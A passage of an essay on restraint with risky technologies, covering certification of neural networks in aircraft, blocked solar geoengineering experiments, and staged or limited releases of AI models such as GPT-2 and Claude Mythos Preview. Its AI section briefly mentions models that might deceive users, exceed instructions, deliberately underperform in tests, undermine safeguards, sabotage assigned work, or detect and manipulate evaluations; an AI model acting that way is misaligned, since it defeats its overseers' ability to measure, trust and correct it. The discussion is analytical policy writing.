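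They can reach such a figure with hardware by duplicating parts. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Duplication does not work for software, which never wears out but can contain mistakes. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail together on the same input.

Regulators therefore judge software largely by how its developers made it. The main standard, DO-178C, sets five levels of rigour, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety. At levels A to C, developers must trace the source code back to written requirements. For example, an autopilot might be required to hold the aircraft's altitude within a certain range. A reviewer can follow that requirement into the design, find the code that implements it, and check the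 tests of that code. Developers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

The method is slow and expensive, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace accidents involving software, including the 737 MAX crashes, to earlier mistakes about what the system should do and what could go wrong.

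### Why a trained network does not fit

Suppose a company wants a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The company can easily write down the overall requirement, but it cannot break that requirement into smaller ones and assign each to a part of the network, because training, not an engineer, set the numbers that determine what the network does. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, the gap in the current approach is that people cannot directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details to what the system is for.

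The usual code tests are also less informative for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software try to exercise every branch of a program. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a few pictures can exercise nearly all its code without showing how it would respond to the next one.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) adds that the behaviour of such a model cannot be separated from its training data. A network trained mostly on dry runways might fail on a snowy one, and a reviewer could not discover this by reading the code. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* similarly states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

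### Three billion hours

Testers could instead fly the network until its record shows that it is safe. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of flying for *T* hours without one is then e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, testers must fly without a failure for long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives *T* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

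For a rate of one in a billion, that comes to about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break. Ten thousand aircraft would need 34 years. A more realistic programme, with a hundred aircraft flying non-stop for a year without a failure, would show only that the rate was below about one in 290,000 hours, which is more than 3,000 times the target rate.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Using a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running one copy of the system should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure.

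They assumed that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, so the times between failures follow an exponential distribution. They point out that even more testing is necessary if this chance changes over time. The testing must also be done under real operating conditions, and the testers must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the developers change the program, the hours flown by the old version no longer count directly towards the new one. Retraining a network would raise the same problem.

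Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to find and fix faults, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. They tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. This would work well if the versions failed independently, but in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. People find the same parts of a problem difficult. Networks trained on the same data might well fail on the same inputs too.

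The argument does not apply to all software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a system that handles one input a day would need about 16 months of testing instead of a million years, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save them no time.

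Nobody can test conventional flight software for 3 billion hours either. Regulators accept it because engineers understand it well enough to justify claims about cases they have not tested. Engineers mostly lack that understanding of neural networks, and testing cannot make up for it.

### Three partial solutions

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a small network will behave properly. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It was designed to look up its advice in a table too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained a set of small networks to imitate the table. A team at Stanford University then wrote a program that could prove how a network would behave for every input in a given range. It proved, for instance, that one network would always advise a hard right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left.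 It also found a case in which another network broke a rule.

A proof of this kind gives stronger assurance than any number of test flights, but it covers only what someone has expressed in numbers. The ACAS Xu networks took in a few measurements, such as distance and speed, whereas a camera image contains a vast number of values, and nobody can write a formula that identifies every image that contains a runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems for flight control and collision avoidance.

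Another approach is to use the network but have a conventional program overrule it when necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard. A guard can be simple because it does not depend on how the main system works. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, checks only a few temperatures, pressures and flows. If engineers can certify the guard to a high standard, they do not need to trust the network as much.

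A guard works best when danger is easy to define. It can stop a network from flying too slowly or banking too steeply. But if the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the speed and angle of descent may look normal, so the guard needs another source of information, such as satellite positioning. It also needs something safe to do after taking over. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in the company and national frameworks for AI safety that they examined. Those frameworks dealt with bad behaviour by adjusting the model itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

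AI is easiest to introduce where mistakes matter less. Airlines and manufacturers have used it to predict when parts will need maintenance, plan routes and support decisions. Some of these uses are now moving into the cockpit. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options, while "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

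A human decision-maker is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The FAA's reliance on pilots to correct MCAS is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

### The rules in 2026

European rules are the most advanced, but they are unfinished. EASA sorts AI systems by their level of human involvement. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's supervision, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no human involvement. In November 2025, EASA proposed general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. The public could comment until March 2026, and in September, according to Ryan, EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also drafted guidance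 on level 3 systems and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but such guidance comes well before binding rules.

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the missing technical standard. The draft they presented in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may use it for software up to level C, which excludes software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and mid-2027 for a report on reinforcement learning.

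The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation, and it favours building on existing methods. It gives no timeline (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*), whereas EASA's roadmap forecasts fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

Seven years is a long time to spend on a standard that stops at the middle level. But this restraint, unlike the one on heritable genome editing, has a group of people whose job is to define the evidence that would end it. Employees of Airbus and the electronics company Thales chair EUROCAE's side of the committee. They have an obvious interest in a standard that manufacturers can meet, though a lax one would help them little if regulators rejected it.

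### One pilot at the controls

European regulators have already had to decide whether more automation could replace a person in the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flew alone, which would let airlines operate some of them with fewer pilots. EASA asked a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

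*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. In the experiments, one pilot was away from the controls for up to 150 minutes. During one emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Existing systems could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision a second pilot would question.

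The researchers also considered what would happen if the lone pilot fell ill. An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average, and the team found no sensor as reliable. The sleeping pilot might then need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the pilot on duty could not leave the seat and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, less than the planned 150 minutes.

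The report concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a narrower finding than saying the plan is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they intended to build, so nobody could judge how well those systems would work. This missing information counted against the manufacturers because they had to show that the change was safe, whereas it would have helped them if opponents had been required to prove the danger.

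EASA accepted the conclusion and turned to better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. It may reconsider if the new technology proves its benefit in ordinary two-pilot flights. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, because a second pilot is there to cope if the technology fails. But a system that works well with two alert pilots might still be inadequate for one.

Waiting also cost little, because Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of such a change. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, doubts that the added risks could ever be made tolerable. Pilots' jobs are at stake, but the official study supports IFALPA's view of the present technology.

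### Why competition has not weakened the rules

For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 study for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry and examined how it was using automation. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, Hunt found little evidence that competition would outweigh safety, and preliminary signs of a gentle "race to the top". He found this even though airlines have thin profit margins and could save money through automation, which might lead companies to press for lower standards. Military aviation was even more cautious than commercial aviation.

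Hunt's main explanation is that accidents are extremely expensive for companies, as Boeing found with the 737 MAX. A crash also makes travellers nervous about flying with any airline, so airlines discourage manufacturers from competing over safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Companies also share information about their mistakes unusually openly, and they hesitate to sell AI for critical functions until regulators have settled the standards.

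People who work in aviation have an incentive to describe it as careful, so interviews alone are not strong evidence. Boeing's conduct over the 737 MAX shows that competition can lead a company to compromise on safety in ways that outsiders do not see. But Hunt also looked at what companies had deployed. He found AI in maintenance and planning but not in control of the aircraft, which supports what his interviewees told him. This pattern also reflects the certification rules, which make approval so slow and expensive that companies might have held back even without any special concern for safety.

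### Does the caution cost lives?

EASA itself accepts that some uses of AI demonstrably improve safety, including in ways that conventional methods could not. If a network could prevent accidents that pilots now cause, delaying it would lead to avoidable deaths. Ashmore similarly argues that software developers who can measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

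For large airlines this objection is fairly weak. The risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline is less than 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). A new system could raise that risk far more than it could lower it. Companies can also get many of the benefits without putting a network in control, for example by using AI to spot warning signs in safety reports.

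The objection is stronger for small private aircraft, which have a much worse safety record and often only one pilot. If that pilot collapses, passengers would be better off with an automatic landing system that sometimes fails than with none. A regulator would therefore be wrong to compare such a system with a healthy airline crew.

Airlines accept the delay partly because their rivals have to accept it too, as with the grounding of the MAX. Insurers probably accept it because they pay much of the bill for a crash, and they have no past losses from which to price a new kind of flight control.

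## Solar geoengineering: blocked experiments and missing knowledge

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. Aircraft makers that want to use neural networks can submit their evidence to a regulator, but no authority has that job for solar geoengineering, and scientists have struggled to collect the evidence at all. Two research teams planned small outdoor experiments, one with 150 litres of water and the other with at most two kilograms of mineral dust, but both teams abandoned their plans.

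### What volcanoes can and cannot teach

In the best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release fine particles, or a gas that turns into them, about 20 kilometres up. The particles would reflect a small fraction of incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, global temperatures fell by roughly 0.5°C for about two years (Hester and Segall, 2026, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*). Hardly anyone doubts that the method would cool the planet.

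Scientists also know some of the side effects of sulphate, which eruptions leave in the stratosphere. It destroys ozone and warms the stratosphere. Chemists have documented the ozone loss fairly well, but nobody yet understands how the warming would change the way air moves there, according to the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory that planned one of the two experiments.

An eruption is a single burst whose particles fall out of the air within a few years. People would have to keep spraying for decades, and researchers have not learned from volcanoes what a permanent layer would do to rainfall in India or West Africa, so they rely on climate models. Zarakas, Chay and colleagues (2026), in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*, released simulations converted to a finer local scale, partly so that others could examine the uncertainty the conversion adds.

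Stopping would be dangerous too. The particles would offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so if spraying ended abruptly, that warming would arrive quickly. Researchers call this "termination shock". Its size would depend on how much warming the particles had been offsetting, so a long and successful programme would be the hardest to end safely.

### Why it looks cheap

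AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, puts the direct cost of stratospheric aerosol injection at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even at the highest cost and the lowest benefit, the return is a hundred to one. AI Impacts is a research group that looks for cases in which people passed up a valuable technology, and its other examples include nuclear power and vaccine trials.

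There are good reasons to doubt that ratio. The benefit is most of the avoided cost of climate change, so it assumes that injection works and has mild side effects. Heninger writes that the risks are much smaller than those of continued warming, but he also says countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. If so, the estimated benefit is partly a guess. The direct cost also leaves out losses in solar power and possibly in crops, which he puts at up to about $100 billion a year, at least ten times the cost of the spraying.

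The benefits are also spread across the world. Heninger estimates that a large country might gain a net $10 billion or so a year. A coastal city could protect itself with dikes for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little and might lose customers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the real temptation might be closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also found that rogue players were unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

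### Two bathtubs of water

The first of the two experiments was part of a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). According to the University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*, engineers would use a helium balloon to hold up a one-kilometre hose and pump water through it. They wanted to see how the balloon and hose behaved in different weather, because a hose 20 times as long might one day carry particles to the stratosphere.

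The experiment would have used only enough water to fill two bathtubs, but opponents called the equipment a "trojan hose" because they thought it would bring large-scale deployment closer (Wilsdon 2012, *Don't dismiss geoengineering*). In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called the experiment off for three reasons (Watson 2012, *Testbed news*). No international agreement governed such work. Someone had applied for a patent on the delivery method before the project began, and most of the team learned of it only a year in. Resolving both problems would take so long that the results would come too late to be much use to the project's computer models.

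Watson believed the experiment was almost completely harmless to the environment, but felt that even a small demonstration of the hardware was premature. Many of his colleagues disagreed. They could point out that aircraft able to carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere already existed, so the hose would not have been the first means of deployment.

### Two kilograms of dust

Harvard's David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned a more ambitious study, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon would carry instruments to an altitude of about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, at first calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone. Propellers would mix the material into a plume about one kilometre long and 100 metres across. The balloon would then move back and forth through the plume to measure how the particles clumped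 together, scattered light and changed the chemistry of the air.

The team had a good scientific reason to experiment outdoors. Laboratory work suggested that calcium carbonate would absorb less heat than sulphate and destroy less ozone, but the stratosphere contains none naturally, so nobody knew how it would react there. The Keutsch Group also warned that flaws in existing simulations might "make the simulations look too good". Better measurements could therefore have strengthened the case against deployment. As for the danger, the team said that a test using sulphate instead would release less of it than an airliner does in one minute of flight.

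After an American company dropped out because it could no longer obtain launch services, the team turned to the Swedish Space Corporation, which launches balloons near Kiruna, and planned a flight for June 2021 that never took place. The flight would have tested only the equipment and carried no particles. Kiruna is in the Sámi homeland, but nobody from Harvard had consulted the Sámi. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023) reports that the Sámi heard about the flight from an Indigenous campaign group.

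In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council complained about this and attacked the technology itself, calling it a "mega-technofix" that carried "risks of catastrophic consequences". In March 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation suspended the flight. Harvard's independent advisory committee recommended waiting for public discussion in Sweden, and the Keutsch Group agreed.

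It is unclear whether consultation would have saved the flight. Oksanen contrasts SCoPEx with a cloud-brightening experiment at the Great Barrier Reef, which went ahead with the consent of the local Indigenous organisation and with one of its members observing. The comparison suggests that consultation can help, but people living beside a dying reef may have more reason to welcome an attempt to cool it. The Saami Council objected to the aim of SCoPEx as well as to Harvard's handling of it, so the Council might have refused even if it had been consulted.

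The team suspended its work in 2023, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harvard's statement, *An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock), gives no reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the shutdown to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents, and campaigners claimed credit for it. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, who include a former head of the advisory committee, write in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) that SCoPEx would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind anywhere. Harvard had to invent its own rules for the experiment, and they argue that common rules, set in advance, could reduce such conflicts.

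### A condition that prevents its own fulfilment

Governments will not deploy solar geoengineering because too little is known about it. Experiments would supply that knowledge, but opponents block them because they see them as steps towards deployment. According to AI Impacts, people oppose experiments because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, and their opposition has prevented the experiments that could show this.

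The countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" to justify it. That condition is reasonable, and in theory it can be met, because the decision explicitly exempts small, controlled scientific studies. Yet the two studies most obviously small enough to qualify did not happen. The biologists of the 1970s complained that containment rules had hampered research into the risks, but they could at least carry out their experiments in a secure laboratory. Geoengineering researchers don't have that option for experiments at the scale of the stratosphere, because no laboratory is that large.

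In the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, hundreds of researchers went beyond opposing field trials and urged governments to stop funding research on the subject, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Opponents commonly argue that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that countries have no fair way to decide together how warm the planet should be. More aerosol experiments would not resolve either objection. Opponents also have reason to resist early, before money and careers depend on a project. Oksanen notes that Indigenous peoples have learned from mines and dams that their only chance to stop a project is often at the start.

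Supporters of research reply that a desperate government could deploy solar geoengineering without understanding it. Wilsdon thought the worst outcome would be reckless use by companies or countries acting alone, and wanted research, ethical reflection and regulation to advance together. However, the climate scientist Alan Robock, quoted by Climate Central (2012), wrote that outdoor research was unethical without rules to protect society from environmental dangers, and wanted scientists to use only computer models until such rules existed.

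Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, a plan for studying sulphur-based injection, estimates that small experiments would remove about 25% of the uncertainty over how well the particles cool the planet. Larger releases, to test how the particles spread around the globe, would raise that to about 66%. If the phases ran one after another, the work would take 10 to 22 years and cost $370 million to $1.4 billion. The next phase is "monitored cooling", in which scientists would check their predictions as the planet began to cool.

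These are rough estimates from people who want the research done, but they partly support both sides. A field trial the size of SCoPEx is too small to count as deployment, and forbidding it means giving up useful knowledge that could be gained at almost no physical risk. But opponents are right that the research has no natural stopping point short of deployment, because some questions can be answered only by cooling the planet.

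### British money, private money and American bans

Britain has made the largest recent attempt to fill these gaps in knowledge with public money. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects. Symes, who directs the programme, argues in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (2026) that uncertainty is the reason to do the research, since current policies put the world on course for at least 2.8°C of warming. Watson now leads one of the projects, which will fly drones through volcanic plumes to study naturally released particles.

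Five of the projects include outdoor experiments. Each needs local consultation, a published environmental assessment, review by an independent committee and final approval from ARIA's chief executive. By spring 2026 only one had carried out an experiment with ARIA funding, according to the agency. That team pumps seawater onto Arctic ice in Canada to thicken it, a method that does not involve the stratosphere. No ARIA-funded outdoor experiment had taken place in Britain.

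Private companies have acted with much less formality. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had released about 0.1 tons in all, and it was still launching balloons in February 2026. That total is roughly 50 times the most SCoPEx would have released at once. Many researchers dislike the company because they think it discredits their work. It may not last, because Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

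Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, is a more serious challenger. It has raised $75 million, according to SRM360, an information service on solar geoengineering, and is developing particles of silica, some with a calcium carbonate core. It hopes to win government contracts to make, spread and monitor the particles. Its business plan relies on patenting them, although a patent application helped to end SPICE. Keith, who now works at the University of Chicago, told DW that a particle that is safe in the stratosphere might become dangerous by the time it comes down. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* cites a Politico report that Stardust told investors in 2023 it had tried out "test particles" at low altitude.

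Some American states, by contrast, have banned solar geoengineering. Tennessee did so in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, most of which failed. Florida's law makes some violations a felony with fines of up to $100,000 and requires public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment. The state has found no violations, and there were probably none to find, since it had received no applications for weather modification in 68 years.

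Some support for these bans comes from the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, the false belief that aircraft trails contain toxic chemicals spread on purpose. Hester and Segall, who favour permits over bans, say that about a tenth of Americans believe it. They also acknowledge that supporters of the bans have a fair complaint, because federal law requires people who modify the weather to report what they do but gives the agency that collects the reports no power to stop them.

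### Is the restraint weakening?

The taboo against discussing geoengineering has largely disappeared. Scientists published one or two papers a year on the subject until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006; by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies are increasingly seeking a strategic advantage from the technology while governance lags behind.

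Restraint on outdoor work is weakening too, but unevenly. It stopped university scientists, who depend on their reputations, advisory committees and launch partners, but it didn't stop a start-up from launching balloons. As in the case of He Jiankui, who created gene-edited babies, disapproval worked best on the people most likely to publish what they found. Restraint on deployment still holds, since nobody is cooling the planet on a meaningful scale.

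Limited understanding matters most at that last stage. Heninger thinks large countries are unwilling to rely on the technology without outdoor experiments to measure its effects and risks. That seems right, given the harm that accidentally disrupting the monsoon could do. Limited understanding explains much less about why the experiments failed, since nobody seriously feared that two bathtubs of water would do harm. The objections were ethical and political, and concerned consent, ownership, governance and the effect on emissions cuts.

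The lack of anyone who would profit has probably done as much as either to hold back solar geoengineering. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could capture the gains, and adds that the costs of warming are not yet very high. Both conditions are changing, since warming continues and Stardust has investors who will make money only if some government buys.

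## AI models released in stages or to selected users, 2019 to 2026

AI developers now give up sales whenever they hold back a model, whereas few companies stand to profit from cooling the planet. Developers have seldom abandoned a model altogether. More often, they have released a weaker version first or given only selected users access to the full one.

Fear of misuse was behind most of these decisions until 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers knew roughly what their models could do and did not want criminals or propagandists to use them. A developer may also worry that it cannot predict whether a model will, for example, deceive its users or exceed its instructions. Limiting access to trustworthy users helps against misuse but does little about unexpected behaviour by the model.

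### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no product to sell, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue plausibly for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. It also showed some ability to summarise, translate and answer questions, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those tasks.

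OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the trained GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications". People might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI said there might be other uses it could not yet anticipate, and that it was not sure withholding the model was the right decision. Its uncertainty was about what people would do with the text, and it did not suggest that GPT-2 might do harm on its own.

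In February 2019, OpenAI published a version of its language model GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The full model had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared larger versions with selected researchers so that they could study the likely effects.

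OpenAI never set a standard that GPT-2 had to meet before release. In August 2019, it planned to publish the full model within a few months unless misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings changed its mind. The burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who wanted to withhold the model, whereas the scientists who oppose mirror bacteria put it on anyone who wants to build them.

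OpenAI had expected others to reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first and to gain time for discussion. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld its full model for nearly nine months, but the public had access to a comparable one after about six.

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating because they had helped it anticipate malicious uses. When it released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But people can pass off machine-written text without anyone noticing, and the most capable version had only just come out, so this does not show that the fear was exaggerated. The delay did OpenAI little harm, and it gave researchers time to work on detecting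 machine-written text.

A staged release depends on keeping control of the model's weights, the file that contains its parameters, because a developer cannot recall the file once others have copied it. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). By then OpenAI had begun selling access to its best models over the internet while keeping the weights private, which let it watch for misuse and withdraw a model.

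### A pause that no laboratory took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and also that even the creators of such systems could not understand, predict or reliably control them. This unpredictability was a central reason for the proposed pause, but had not been a central reason for holding back GPT-2.

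No leading laboratory observed the pause. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. The letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one, but no government did.

The 2023 signatories wanted companies in fierce competition to interrupt their most important work for six months, whereas the biologists of 1974 had paused a few types of experiment before anyone had a product. The signatories hoped the laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check, but nobody knew whether that was long enough to write such rules, or how to show that a model satisfied them.

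### Company policies and the behaviour of rivals

Anthropic tried a more selective approach in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which Anthropic would require stronger safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need better defences against misuse and theft of the model's weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, records that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

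This seemed a sensible way to handle limited understanding, because nobody had to predict when a dangerous ability would appear, as long as the company could recognise it and respond in time. The policy led Anthropic to activate stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic found the added burden reasonable.

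OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so OpenAI would need adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it would require safeguards during development as well. The company's leadership would make the decisions, with advice from a group of internal safety leaders.

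OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

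The conditions would prevent OpenAI from simply copying a reckless rival. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and its promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival means little if the rival has hardly any. The clause also makes OpenAI's restraint depend on the least careful developer. When a regulator grounds an airline's aircraft, the airline cannot resume flights by arguing that a competitor's aircraft are less safe.

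The framework was also better suited to misuse than to unpredictable behaviour. OpenAI applied its thresholds only to risks that met several criteria, including that they be measurable. Biological, chemical and cyber abilities qualified, as did AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI put models' tendencies to underperform deliberately in tests or undermine their safeguards in a category for further research, because it did not yet have mature ways to evaluate them. Those risks therefore could not trigger the thresholds, even if being unable to measure them was itself a reason for caution.

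OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Six years earlier, it had withheld GPT-2 largely because people might use it to deceive others on a large scale.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk. But passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results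 arrive.

This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to win support for common rules. But American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards that much more capable models would need. It cited RAND's judgement that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

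Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That could well be true of a long pause by one of several evenly matched companies. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and every one of its rivals could make it too.

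Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. By "highly capable" it roughly means able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Both conditions depend on facts that competitors may keep secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. It would stop delaying once it no longer believed its lead was significant, even if it was still ahead.

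The new policy is firmer about misuse than about the models' behaviour. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. Because a model might sabotage the work people give it, the company promises to report on its models' tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to be able to make a strong case that sabotage will not lead to catastrophe, but does not guarantee that it can, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

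The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments had any value. The earlier policy had produced real safeguards, so that conclusion goes too far, but a company that can rewrite its own rules gives outsiders little assurance about what it will do when those rules become difficult to follow. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

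### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

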